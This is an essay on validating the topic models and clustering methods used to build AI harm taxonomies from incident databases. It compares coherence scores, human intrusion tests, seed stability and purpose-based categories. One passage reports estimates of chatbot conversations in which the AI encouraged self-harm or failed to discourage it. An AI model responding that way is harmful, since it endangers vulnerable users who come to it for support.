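NMF and LDA each found a group of reports about self-driving cars. The groups contain 193 and 201 records and share 164, whereas two random groups of those sizes would share about 11. The kappa of 0.82 would be respectable for two trained people using a codebook. The common seed can't explain the match, because NMF took its starting values from the data rather than at random. The agreement therefore supports the view that this category is robust, since the reports have enough vocabulary in common to stay together under either method. The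 facial recognition category also holds up fairly well.

The group's leading words in k-means are "tesla", "car", "driving", "self" and "autopilot", with "musk" and "elon" close behind. The category the algorithms share may therefore be Tesla more than automated driving, and they might not group reports about another company's driverless taxis with it as reliably. Subject tags may also have helped hold the group together. The OECD's page on the monitor's current method lists "self-driving car" and "facial recognition" among the tags it uses to retrieve news. If the 2024 records had similar tags in their "concepts" field, the two most stable themes were partly in the text before the algorithms were run. Both themes are also technologies, which leaves open whether they can serve as categories of harm.

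The two methods agree much less outside these compact themes. In the ChatGPT row, LDA's topic includes two-thirds of NMF's records, but NMF's includes only 42 percent of LDA's. A regulator counting generative AI incidents would therefore get 237 from NMF and 375 from LDA. The authors don't report the overlap for algorithmic bias, but even if all 352 records in NMF's topic were also among LDA's 1,035, kappa could not exceed 0.42.

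The paper nevertheless uses these themes to justify recommending compulsory audit trails for hiring algorithms. Discrimination in hiring falls under algorithmic bias, the theme whose size the four methods disagree on most. There may be other good reasons for such audits.

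## The view that a topic model is an instrument that must be validated

Many communication researchers and computational social scientists treat a topic model as an instrument, like a psychologist's questionnaire meant to measure tolerance. On this view, a topic is a measurement, and its name is a claim about what it measures. That claim needs its own evidence, which agreement between algorithms doesn't provide. For instance, NMF and LDA produce matching topics on self-driving cars, but the match doesn't show whether the topic measures harm or press interest in Tesla.

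In 2013 the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart gave the field a rule for automated text analysis: "validate, validate, validate". In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) explain why topic models need so much checking. The inventors of LDA, a topic model, presented it in 2003 as a tool for retrieving and classifying documents, and social scientists only later began to measure concepts with it. Researchers also have to work out, after fitting a topic model, what, if anything, it has measured. And most topic models are used only once. A team usually builds, checks and uses its model within a single paper, as the Fordham researchers did with AI incidents, whereas scholars tested NOMINATE, a method that infers legislators' ideology from their votes, at length before thousands of studies relied on it.

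Small differences in a topic's name can change what a finding means. In a model of Facebook posts by US senators, Ying and colleagues found a topic with leading words such as "health", "care", "access", "affordable" and "medicaid". It could be called "healthcare" or "reproductive rights". A finding that female legislators post more about this topic would mean something quite different under each name.

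### Four decisions behind every topic

Maier, Waldherr and colleagues, who studied what campaign groups write online about food safety, provide the most detailed guide to these problems in *Applying LDA topic modeling in communication research* (2018). They divide the work into four challenges: preprocessing the texts, choosing the parameters, checking reliability and interpreting the topics.

Maier and colleagues began preprocessing by stripping menus, adverts and copyright notices from 344,456 downloaded web pages, then filtered the pages for relevance. That left 186,557 documents, of which only 87,692 were unique. They recommend next splitting the text into words, converting everything to lower case, deleting punctuation, deleting stop words, reducing words to their dictionary forms, and dropping the very rare and very common ones, in that order. Converting to lower case comes before deleting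 stop words because a stop-word list that contains "the" may miss "The". Rare words should go last, since several rare forms of one word may together be common enough to keep. Maier and colleagues prefer dictionary forms to stems because a stemmer cuts "organized" down to "organ".

To choose the parameters, they fitted 18 models, with 30, 50 or 70 topics and six values of α. They used coherence to choose the best α for each number of topics, but not to choose the number itself. Four researchers compared the three remaining models to see which best represented the contentious issues in the food-safety debate. They chose 50 topics because the 30-topic model merged separate issues, and many topics in the 70-topic model could be traced to single websites or minor events. The Fordham team, by contrast, chose 15 topics using coherence alone.

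On reliability, they want every LDA study to report how far its topics return in repeated runs.

Interpreting the topics took the most work. Two researchers independently reviewed a summary sheet for each of the 50 topics and together discarded 13 as neither meaningful nor coherent. For each of the other 37, the team then read ten randomly chosen documents in which the topic made up more than half of the text. Nearly a quarter of the topics that had passed the first review (nine of 37) failed this one, either because the documents had no common subject or because they came from a single website and had nothing to do with the debate. The team had preferred this model to 17 others, yet only 28 of its 50 topics were usable.

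The sheets also included the Hirschman-Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration that would suit AI incidents. It adds up the squared shares of a topic's sources, so it equals 1 if a single website supplies the whole topic. It can also be applied to countries. In the AIID's summer group on political influence operations, Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 incidents, which alone add 0.56² = 0.31 to the index. A reader who saw that figure would know that much of the category reflects one country.

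### Coherence scores and human judgement

Coherence is the cheapest check because it needs no people. The usual version is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two leading words of a topic occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI = log(P(both) ÷ (P(first) × P(second))) ÷ −log P(both)

Suppose that "scam" and "cryptocurrency" each occur in 10 percent of passages and that 5 percent contain both. If the words were unrelated, only 1 percent would contain both. Their normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is then log 5 ÷ log 20, or 0.54. NPMI is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that never occur apart. A topic's score combines the NPMI of all pairs of its leading words. The score can show that these words belong together in some body of text, but it can't show that the documents assigned to the topic belong together or that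 the topic's name fits.

It is doubtful that automated coherence scores track what people find coherent. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that presented topic models based on neural networks and claimed more coherent topics than earlier models. None included a systematic evaluation by people. About three in four didn't state which body of text they had used to calculate coherence, although the score depends on it.

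The team then ran the missing experiment with LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, which they fitted separately to Wikipedia and New York Times articles. Each model had 50 topics. For each model and corpus, the team tried 164 settings and kept the one with the highest NPMI. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each tested topic. In one task, the workers rated on a three-point scale how closely related the topic's leading words were. In the other, they looked for an intruder, a word that the researchers had inserted from another topic.

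NPMI ranked D-VAE clearly first and LDA second. People saw much less difference, and D-VAE did better on the intruder task but not in the ratings, where LDA was ahead. Across topics, the correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.48, depending on the task and the texts, excluding a small held-out sample. To test how this affects the choice of a model, Hoyle and colleagues drew pairs of 50-topic sets from their pool a thousand times and treated each pair as two competing models. When NPMI showed a significant difference, people saw no meaningful one in 31 to 48 percent of cases. A rival coherence score did better, but even at its best it was wrong about a fifth of the time.

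Part of the reason is that NPMI rewards obscure topics. One D-VAE topic consisted of stock-market abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". Its NPMI was 0.56, among the highest, but people rated it 1.60 out of 3. Crowdworkers said they knew the words in D-VAE's topics about 70 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for the other two models. People who follow markets might have rated the topic higher, so the gap between its NPMI and its rating isn't due only to NPMI.

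The Fordham team chose 15 topics over 20 because of a coherence gap of 0.02, and nothing in the results of Hoyle and colleagues suggests that readers would notice so small a difference.

### Tests with human readers

Jonathan Chang and colleagues devised the word intrusion task in 2009. It asks people to find the word that doesn't belong with the others, such as "gun" in Ying and colleagues' example of "tax", "payment", "gun", "spending" and "debt". If most people find the intruder, the other words probably have a recognisable theme. But a good topic can fail this test. Hoyle and colleagues had an LDA topic with the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", and only 23 percent of people found the intruder, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing among six words. The topic was property listings in the New York Times, which anyone who had opened a few of the articles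 would have recognised.

Topic intrusion, from the same 2009 work, tests whether the model has assigned topics to texts sensibly, which word intrusion can't do. People read a text and see four lists of leading words, three from the topics with the most weight in that text and one from a topic with little weight. They then pick the list that doesn't belong. The test requires a model that gives each text several topics, so it doesn't work directly for k-means or HDBSCAN. Ying and colleagues also found it sensitive to which eight words rank highest in each topic.

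They therefore designed a variant in which people see four sets of four words and look for the one set that doesn't come from the same topic as the others. To see whether such tests can detect a bad model, they fitted five models to 163,642 posts by senators. They stopped one after a single round of fitting and gave a different one 500 topics, far too many for such short texts. The unfinished model came last in all three tests, and the one with 500 topics did worse than one with 100. For the 100-topic model, people found the odd set nearly 85 percent of the time. The results were almost the same when the team repeated the tests.

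The unfinished model's topics looked reasonable at first glance, so readers have little chance of noticing a bad model if a paper prints only the top words of each topic.

None of these tests uses topic names, but Ying and colleagues added two that do. In the first, people see a document and four topic names, and pick the one that doesn't belong to any of the document's leading topics. In the second, they pick the best of four names, only one of which belongs to the document's main topic. The researchers compared two sets of names for 20 topics. They wrote one set after reading 50 documents per topic, and research assistants wrote the other from each topic's leading words alone. The researchers named one topic "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights" and another "Student Loan/Debt", while the assistants named them "Planned Parenthood" and "Economy". Crowdworkers did better with the researchers' names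 in both tests.

The result shows that label tests can distinguish careful names from careless ones, at least for clear topics. Ying and colleagues had picked the 20 topics on which their own labels agreed best, so vague topics may be harder to test. The difficulty also depends on the alternatives. People did much better when the wrong names could come from foreign and military affairs than when all four names were about domestic policy. In a test of AI harm labels, the alternatives to "online fraud" should include close neighbours such as "impersonation", because telling it apart from "self-driving cars" would prove little.

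Label tests are for checking names that researchers have already chosen. When Ying and colleagues let crowdworkers pick a topic's name from a list, the workers tended to prefer specific names even for broad topics. Crowdworkers asked to name the topic with the leading words "video", "fake", "account" and "woman" might therefore name it after the offence in whichever report they had just read.

### Documents, hand coding and outside events

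Close reading of a topic's top documents is hard to replace. It led Maier and colleagues to discard nine topics. But researchers usually read the documents that the model is most certain about, so they learn little about doubtful cases and nothing about relevant documents that the model put elsewhere. Readers of a paper also can't judge the result from a statement that the team read the documents, so Ying and colleagues left close reading out when they counted the checks in published articles.

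Comparing a topic model's output with hand coding can reveal documents the model missed. People code a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and the researchers calculate each topic's precision and recall. However, someone has to define the categories first, and a poor codebook makes the comparison poor too. If a good codebook already exists, there is much less reason to use a topic model.

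Another way to validate a topic model is to check whether it finds the categories that experts already know. Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues (2021), in *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models*, tested this on 24,532 political news texts and 5,994 documents about microorganisms. Their lists of known topics came from earlier studies in which people had cleaned up the output of topic models, so such models can find every topic listed. Even so, the best models found only 64 percent of the news topics and 44 percent of the biological ones. Models with few topics found only the common subjects, which suggests that a 15-topic model could miss rare harms.

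Korenčić and colleagues also looked for easier ways to identify a good model. Coherence had no strong and consistent relation to how many known topics a model found, and stability, the tendency to produce similar topics each time, had no relation to it. This is the most direct evidence against treating robust categories as good ones, because a model can return the same topics in every run and still miss half of what an expert would look for.

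Topics can also be checked against events and facts outside the texts. In an early example that Ying and colleagues describe, Grimmer showed that US senators issue more press releases on the subjects of the committees they chair. This pattern is expected, so a model that failed to show it would be suspect. Reddit posts about grief over lost AI companions peaked when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which is the same kind of evidence. But this check only works for topics that can be compared with a known event or statistic, and algorithmic bias has no obvious one. A topic can also rise and fall at the right times while containing many documents that don't belong in it.

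### Four checks on the same press releases

These checks measure different qualities, so it matters which one a researcher uses. In *Topic Model Validation Methods and their Impact on Model Selection and Evaluation*, Bernhard, Teuffenbach and Boomgaarden (2023) applied four of them to 218,471 press releases from Austrian political parties, comparing LDA with Top2Vec, a close relative of BERTopic.

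They selected two models of each kind based on coherence and a first reading. Three student assistants then looked for one intruder among ten words, and one researcher read ten documents per topic. Finally, the team compared the number of press releases in each model's unemployment topic with official unemployment figures.

| | LDA, 40 topics | LDA, 50 topics | Top2Vec, 30 topics | Top2Vec, 63 topics |
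|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders found (guessing: 10%) | 24.2% | 18.0% | 84.4% | 75.1% |
| Topics with one clear subject | 13 (32.5%) | 15 (30.0%) | 26 (86.7%) | 57 (90.5%) |
| Topics that mix two subjects | 16 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Topics with no clear subject | 11 | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation with unemployment | −0.35 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Coherence, measured by NPMI, was above 0.96 for every LDA model with at least ten topics and between 0.22 and 0.38 for Top2Vec. Bernhard and colleagues had expected LDA to score higher, because it builds topics from words that occur together, so they compared NPMI only within each method. A researcher who relied on coherence alone would have trusted LDA models whose intruders people could hardly find. The LDA scores are also suspiciously high. Hoyle and colleagues report an average of 0.156 for LDA on Wikipedia, and a value of 0.96 means that the leading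 words almost never occur apart, which is typical of repeated boilerplate.

Within each method, the checks favoured different models:

| Check | Better LDA model | Better Top2Vec model |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 50 topics, by very little | 63 topics |
| Word intrusion | 40 topics, but both poor | 30 topics |
| Reading documents | 40 topics | 63 topics, by a little |
| Unemployment figures | neither | no real difference |

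Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the choice of check can determine which model a researcher uses, and so what the study finds. The evidence for this is weaker for models built with the same method than for models built with different methods. The assistants found 76 of 90 intruders in the smaller Top2Vec model and 142 of 189 in the larger one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The unemployment correlations rest on only 16 points in time. For the two LDA models, the 95 percent intervals run from about −0.72 to 0.18 and from −0.39 to 0.59, so they overlap widely. The comparison based on reading the topics also depends on what is counted. The 40-topic LDA model has fewer meaningless topics, but the researchers had defined a useful model by the number of topics that people can interpret. The 50-topic model has 15 of those and the 40-topic model has 13.

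The difference between LDA and Top2Vec is much too large to be due to chance, and all three checks that went beyond coherence favour Top2Vec. This doesn't prove that LDA is the worse algorithm, because the team removed rare words from the text for LDA but not for Top2Vec. They deleted every word that occurred in less than 0.5 percent of press releases (roughly 1,100), or 1 percent (roughly 2,200) in a second version, which would remove the names of many specific policies.

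### How often researchers use these checks

A review of 789 studies by Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues (2025) gives the broadest picture of practice. It covers work published between January 2004 and March 2022. The team listed everything that the authors of those studies had called validation and arrived at 445 different methods. After merging near-duplicates they had 138, and 32 of these occurred in at least 1 percent of the studies. Some of the most relevant are:

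| Method | Studies | Share of 789 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the topics | 310 | 39% |
| Precision and recall | 199 | 25% |
| Coherence scores | 169 | 21% |
| Comparison with open-ended hand coding | 77 | 10% |
| Reading the top documents | 51 | 6% |
| Comparison with outside events | 48 | 6% |
| Consulting experts on the subject | 35 | 4% |
| Word intrusion | 16 | 2% |

The most common method in the table is also the weakest. If a person can name a topic, the topic is interpretable, but that doesn't show that the name is right. Few studies report the stricter checks. The shares are probably even lower across all topic-model research, because the search only found papers that used some form of the word "valid".

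Practice isn't converging either. The review used entropy to measure how predictable the combinations of methods were from year to year. Entropy falls as a field settles on a few standard combinations, but it stayed about level over the last decade. The type of check did change. The share of studies in which people inspected the topics rose from under 40 percent in 2011 to almost 70 percent in 2022, while the share that calculated error rates fell from 60 percent to about a third.

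The reviewers also had trouble applying their own categories consistently. Two of them coded the same studies for the largest category, model comparison, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09. They traced the disagreement to one method, splitting the documents into separate sets, and recoded every study for that method.

Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading political science journals. Of 20 articles from 2018 to early 2021 that mentioned topic models, 19 listed the leading words for at least some topics, and 11 of those offered no other evidence of what the topics meant. Only five articles reported a check designed for the study's own subject.

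### Whether one standard can fit every purpose

Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues consider a universal set of criteria for validating topic models misguided, so they don't attribute the lack of a standard to neglect. Statisticians can agree on how to test a regression model because it is meant to approximate one real process behind the data, but a collection of texts has no single true set of topics. One model may be best for summarising documents and another for following themes over time, and a test that suits the first may reject the second.

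They don't accept this as a reason to skip validation, and they call skipping it the worst mistake a researcher could make. They say researchers should choose checks that suit the task, explain the choice and describe how they reached their interpretation, as good qualitative researchers do. Researchers should also treat what a topic model suggests as a hypothesis and then test it with another method. Ying and colleagues offer their crowdsourced tests as a general supplement to checks designed for one study. A batch of 500 judgements costs between $25 and $60 and takes a few hours.

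The objection is convincing for exploration, where a researcher only wants ideas about what a collection contains. It is less convincing for AI harm categories whose counts go to lawmakers. Counting is measurement, and whoever publishes a count should know how many incidents in the category don't belong there and how many are missing. Researchers can estimate both numbers by hand coding a random sample, provided the category has a clear definition.

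If each team chooses its own checks, it can also run several and report only the ones its model passes. Bernhard and colleagues propose a plan that would prevent much of this. Before fitting a model, researchers describe a good one, including which topics it should contain and roughly how many. They choose validation methods by asking how they would check the data if strangers had coded it by hand. They then set a pass mark for each method and use separate checks to select the model and to validate it. A team working on AI incidents might decide in advance to reject any model that puts voice-cloning fraud and political deepfakes in the same topic.

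### Checks that an AI harm taxonomy should report

- How the team cleaned the texts and chose the number of categories, and how far the categories return in repeated runs, as Maier and colleagues recommend.
- How many groups the team discarded after reading random documents from each, and why. Maier and colleagues kept 28 of 50.
- For any coherence score, the exact formula and the texts behind it, which most papers in the review by Hoyle and colleagues left unclear.
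- How often outsiders match reports to the right category name when the alternatives include close neighbours, using the label tests of Ying and colleagues.
- What share of a list of known harms the taxonomy recovers, as Korenčić and colleagues measured for news and biology.
- Precision and recall against a hand-coded random sample for every category with a published count. A quarter of the studies that Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues reviewed report these measures.
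- The pass mark for each check, fixed before the first model was run, and which check takes priority if they disagree, following Bernhard and colleagues.

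## The view that harm categories depend on their purpose

Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion than Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues do from the idea that a collection of texts has no single true set of topics. If the same is true of harm categories, a second team that sorts the same incidents differently is not necessarily wrong, because it may need the categories for a different purpose. For example, the Guelph report describes a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of a YouTube star. A police fraud squad and a regulator of video platforms would classify it differently, and neither would have much use for the other's category. The fraud squad would group it with other investment scams, whether or not they involved a celebrity, because it wants to trace the money. The regulator would group it with other fake celebrity videos, including those that caused no financial loss.

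In *Topic models do not model topics*, the linguist Shadrova illustrates the point with the sentence "The King died and then the Queen died". A linguist might say its topic is first the king and then the queen, a literary scholar might say grief, and a social scientist might say royalty. All three bring knowledge from outside the text, so Shadrova concludes that scholars construct topics and cannot simply extract them from word counts.

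Each clustering method optimises a different quantity, so using an algorithm doesn't settle which categories to use. Grimmer and King (2011), in *General Purpose Computer-Assisted Clustering and Conceptualization*, wrote that it is "difficult, if not logically impossible" to predict which method will give a particular person a useful grouping. They therefore proposed a method in which the computer assists that person instead of replacing them.

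Some political scientists now take what they call an agnostic approach. They judge each model by how well it does a specific task, without assuming that it describes how the texts really came about. Discovering a concept and measuring how common it is are different tasks, and a model that does the first well may do the second badly. An analyst might use a clustering algorithm to discover that people grieve for lost AI companions, then discard the clusters and count such cases with a codebook. It doesn't matter where the category came from, but the analyst still has to validate the count separately.

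### Patterns that a reader interprets

Nelson's *Computational Grounded Theory* (2020) turned this division of labour into a procedure. In grounded theory, an older method in sociology, researchers develop their categories while they read instead of fixing them beforehand. In Nelson's version, an algorithm first reduces the texts to lists of words that suggest patterns. The researcher then reads the documents that best represent each list and revises the patterns. Finally, the researcher turns each pattern into something measurable and tests whether it holds across the whole corpus, in case it came from one algorithm or a biased reading.

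Nelson, a sociologist, wanted to know why a similar debate divided American feminists in both the first wave of the movement, which ended in 1920, and the second, which began in 1964. She compared texts from two organisations in Chicago and two in New York, and fitted topic models with 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics. The 20-topic model mixed car maintenance with sexually transmitted infections. The 50-topic model had three separate topics for classes at Hull House, one of the Chicago organisations, which was more detail than she needed, so she chose 40. A historian of adult education could reasonably have chosen 50. Some topics, such as abortion, appeared in all four models, so finding them did not depend on the number chosen.

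Her main finding was a difference between the two cities rather than any of the 40 topics. In both waves, the leading words from New York were abstract ("history", "liberation") and those from Chicago were concrete ("hospital", "school"). She had not noticed this difference when reading sentence by sentence. She then read the ten most representative documents for each of the 12 leading topics. The Chicago groups were providing services such as childcare and legal counselling, or lobbying the state for them. The New York groups were drawing general claims about society from individual women's experiences.

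Nelson used the topics as a guide to reading, so a flawed topic did little damage as long as it led her to documents worth reading. The Fordham team used its topics as the categories of its taxonomy. In such a taxonomy, every report the algorithm misplaces changes a count, so Nelson's tolerance for different models is harder to justify.

Nelson still aims for reliability. She wants other researchers to be able to rerun the computation exactly and then dispute her interpretation of the output, which is difficult when the categories come from hand coding. In *Computational grounded theory revisited*, other social scientists doubt that this is enough. They argue that her method wrongly assumes that algorithms return natural clusters of meaning and that a researcher can understand the texts after limited reading. They want researchers to lead the analysis with help from the computer.

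Shadrova agrees that people construct topics, but she concludes that topic modelling is not an independent research method. People tend to see meaning in random patterns and to prefer patterns that fit what they already believe. An analyst who keeps whichever model seems most useful has little protection against either tendency. This danger is real, since even Ying and colleagues' unfinished model produced plausible topics.

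### Whether coders should agree

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke go further than Nelson. In their method, reflexive thematic analysis, researchers interpret interviews or other texts while examining how their own background shapes their reading. Braun and Clarke dislike the common phrase that themes "emerge" from data, because it obscures the researcher's role in making them. One researcher may do all the coding, and the codes may change until the analysis ends.

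Braun and Clarke also reject coder agreement as a test of quality. They argue that a high kappa shows that two people have learned to apply a codebook in the same way, not that the codebook captures anything important. If a second coder reads a passage differently, the team can discuss the difference and may reach a richer interpretation. Braun and Clarke judge an analysis by its depth and coherence, and by how openly the researchers explain their choices.

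They are right that agreement does not prove validity. But they designed the method to interpret what people mean, and a theme's importance in it does not depend on how often the theme occurs. Counting AI incidents in each category is a different task, so someone who publishes those counts can't use this argument to avoid a reliability test.

### Customised categories for AI incidents

The most explicit version of this view in AI harm research comes from CSET, the Georgetown policy group. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) built a framework from a year of classifying about 100 incidents, and they ask each user to customise it. In every version, an AI harm requires an entity that experienced harm or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the two, so that the harm would not have happened if the system had behaved differently. Users decide what counts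 as an entity, which harms to list and even what counts as AI.

Users adapt the taxonomy in six steps: they review their data and set goals, define the terms, adjust the structure, document every choice with examples of borderline cases, test the result on real incidents, and repeat the process. For example, a vehicle depot that uses AI to schedule repairs might list lost time as a harm, a category few other users would want.

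These choices determine which events count. For their own study of the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann and Frase left out rule-based and statistical formulas, including a decades-old equation for kidney function that underestimated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. An organisation that studies harm from algorithms in general would include the equation. Both choices are defensible, but they would produce different totals for medical harm.

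Hoffmann and Frase warn that findings from sources with different definitions may not be comparable, and that readers may be unable to tell why the findings differ. The documentation is meant to address this by letting others map one customised version onto another.

They also want coders to apply each version consistently. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two CSET annotators classify every incident independently, others review their work, and a random selection gets a further quality check. This procedure makes sense only if the rules give a right answer for each incident. CSET thus leaves coders very little freedom in assigning incidents to categories, even though it allows a lot of freedom in deriving the categories.

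Even so, the annotators disagreed fairly often about intangible harms, which nobody can observe directly. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. Some people would call this an inconvenience, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. A difference in purpose can't explain such disagreements within CSET, because its annotators were working on the same project and disagreed about what counts as harm.

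### Incidents that resist a single classification

Editors of the AI Incident Database have met many cases that no set of rules handles neatly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes four recurring problems.

Unclear timing can make incidents hard to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components came into use, and the harm continued after the accusations, as many children went into foster care. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. Disinformation campaigns raise the same difficulty. The database has an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and others for entire Russian campaigns that contain many such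 events.

The same system can fail many people in nearly the same way. News reports sometimes give too little detail to tell the cases apart, as with an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that covered more than a dozen fatal accidents.

YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer, but it could still harm society by seriously affecting public debate.

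Reporters rarely know how the system worked or how many people it affected. It is even harder to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. In the AI Incident Database, 44 of the first 100 incidents CSET classified are labeled "unclear" in the field that separates actual harm from a near miss.

The first two problems support the purpose-based view. A lawyer seeking compensation would count every Dutch family, while a scholar of government failure would count one scandal, and no further fact would prove either wrong. A taxonomy's scope can also depend on its purpose. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy records technical causes, so it is of little use for a deepfake scam in which the technology worked as the criminals intended. Paeth and colleagues accept that coders need not apply it to such cases.

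Missing facts are a different problem because the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. For example, a driver either had Autopilot switched on before a crash or didn't. The best response is to record the uncertainty, as the same taxonomy does by marking each cause as known or potential. Paeth and colleagues also report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience.

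### Starting from a question

In Mengesha and colleagues' method, the analyst begins with a monitoring question and doesn't use a fixed list of harms. The question specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe, in the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" They borrowed the idea from medicine, where researchers phrase clinical questions in a similar four-part format. One harm can lead to several valid questions, and the format requires the analyst to state which one they are asking.

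Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm. Among conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many does the AI encourage these or fail to discourage them each year? No complete records exist, so they built rough estimates from user numbers and from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, and assumed that other chatbots were similar:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
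|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | down by 44% |

The total rose while the risk per conversation fell. A health service planning for the number of people who need help would look at the second row, and an engineer checking whether safeguards work would look at the third. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "Mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure is falling. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they give that label a probability of only 59 percent.

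The incident databases gave different counts even for a precise question. A language model found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and 8 and 77 in the OECD's monitor. When the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD matches, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Under their procedure, analysts should draw no trend from a database with fewer than three full matches in either year, so they could not have drawn one from the AI Incident Database here.

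The model estimated that the 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all of them from two reports about chatbot use in general. The analyst has to state whether the count refers to reports, victims or conversations, because that choice can change it by a factor of several thousand.

### When officials rely on the counts

A lawmaker who reads that a harm has doubled needs to know whether another team would have reached a similar number from the same reports. Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for professionals who want to know this too. Of the 44 who answered their survey, 42 would use the results on a dashboard if they could trust them. The researchers found that trust would require a transparent and reproducible method, clear criteria for including incidents, and consistency over time.

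Defenders of purpose-built categories can reply that usefulness for a stated question is testable. Once the question is written down, a second team can apply it to the same reports and compare the totals and the incidents behind them. Mengesha and colleagues did this on a small scale when they compared a language model's answers with those of human raters on two questions. Sometimes there is also an outside record to check against. US rules require manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of driverless cars, and Mengesha's team found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Anyone who counts such crashes from news articles can use these reports to check how many they missed.

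This reply works well for assigning incidents, but it doesn't determine which question to ask. In the chatbot example, a company could quote the falling share and its critics the rising total, and both would be quoting the same study correctly. If researchers choose the question before they count, they can't pick the more convenient answer afterwards, but two organisations with opposite interests could still choose different questions from the start.

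"Useful" also has to be defined narrowly, as helping to answer the stated question correctly. Otherwise, a category could count as useful because it exaggerates a harm for a campaigner or hides one for a company. Showing that a category meets this definition still requires validation.

Differences in purpose can't explain every difference in results. When an analyst runs LDA twice with different random seeds, the reports and the question stay the same, so any change in the categories comes from the algorithm. The gap between NMF's and LDA's counts of generative AI incidents in the Fordham data also comes from the algorithms. If both groupings serve a regulator's purpose equally well, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the regulator should see both counts.

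## Do the categories survive a change of random seed?

The simplest test of a machine-made taxonomy is to run the algorithm again with a different random seed and change nothing else. No one seems to have published such a test on AI incident reports, so the evidence has to come from other texts. In tests on news articles, complaints and social media posts, topics with a distinctive vocabulary have usually reappeared, while vaguer ones have often changed or disappeared.

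### Why a new seed can change the result

A small example with k-means shows the problem. Suppose four reports lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high. The two on the left are about fraud, and the two on the right are about political propaganda. The bottom two involve cloned voices, and the top two involve fake videos. An analyst asks for two clusters, and the algorithm uses two of the four reports as its starting centres.

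In this example, the seed determines whether the taxonomy sorts by harm or by medium. Starting from four of the six possible pairs, k-means separates fraud from propaganda, with a sum of squared distances of 4. Starting from the other two, it separates voices from videos, with a sum of 16. That fit is much worse, but the algorithm stops at what statisticians call a local optimum, because every report is already in the cluster with the nearest centre.

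With four reports, running k-means several times and keeping the best fit usually finds the better solution. Three independent starts have a 1 in 27 chance of missing it. A corpus of thousands of reports has far more local optima, and several may fit almost equally well.

LDA and NMF also improve a starting guess step by step, so they can get stuck in the same way. *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) examines this problem in topic models, and Maier and colleagues cite its experiments as evidence of serious reliability problems.

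LDA starts from random topics and then makes random draws, and Maier and colleagues separated the effects of the two. They fitted LDA ten times to each of three collections of web pages about food safety, from Germany, the UK and the US, once with a different random start for each run and once with the same random start for all ten but different later draws. The runs with a common start resembled each other more, so a good part of the variation came from the starting point. They still differed, so the later draws matter too.

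*Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) traces BERTopic's variation between seeds to the UMAP and HDBSCAN steps. HDBSCAN uses no random numbers itself, but a small shift in UMAP's layout can move a report across the density limit that separates a cluster from noise.

### How to compare two runs

Each run lists its topics in an arbitrary order, so an analyst first has to pair them up. Maier and colleagues do this with cosine similarity, which compares the probabilities that two topics give to their leading words:

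cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Here a₁ is the probability of the first word in one topic and b₁ is its probability in the other. Two topics match if no better pairing is available and their cosine is above 0.7. The reliability score is the share of topics with a match, averaged over all pairs of runs.

Suppose a fraud topic gives these probabilities to four words:

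| Word | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| scam | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| voice | 0.02 | 0 |
| money | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| video | 0 | 0.01 |

The cosine is 0.79, so the topics match, although a person might name the first "voice fraud" and the second "video fraud". If the second run had swapped its probabilities for "scam" and "money", the cosine would be 0.64 and the topics would no longer match, even though the second topic would have the same words and very likely the same name.

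Jaccard overlap divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of distinct words across both lists, ignoring the probabilities. If two lists of ten words share six, they contain 14 distinct words, so the overlap is 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43. The measure is stricter than it looks, because even lists that share nine of their ten words reach only 0.82.

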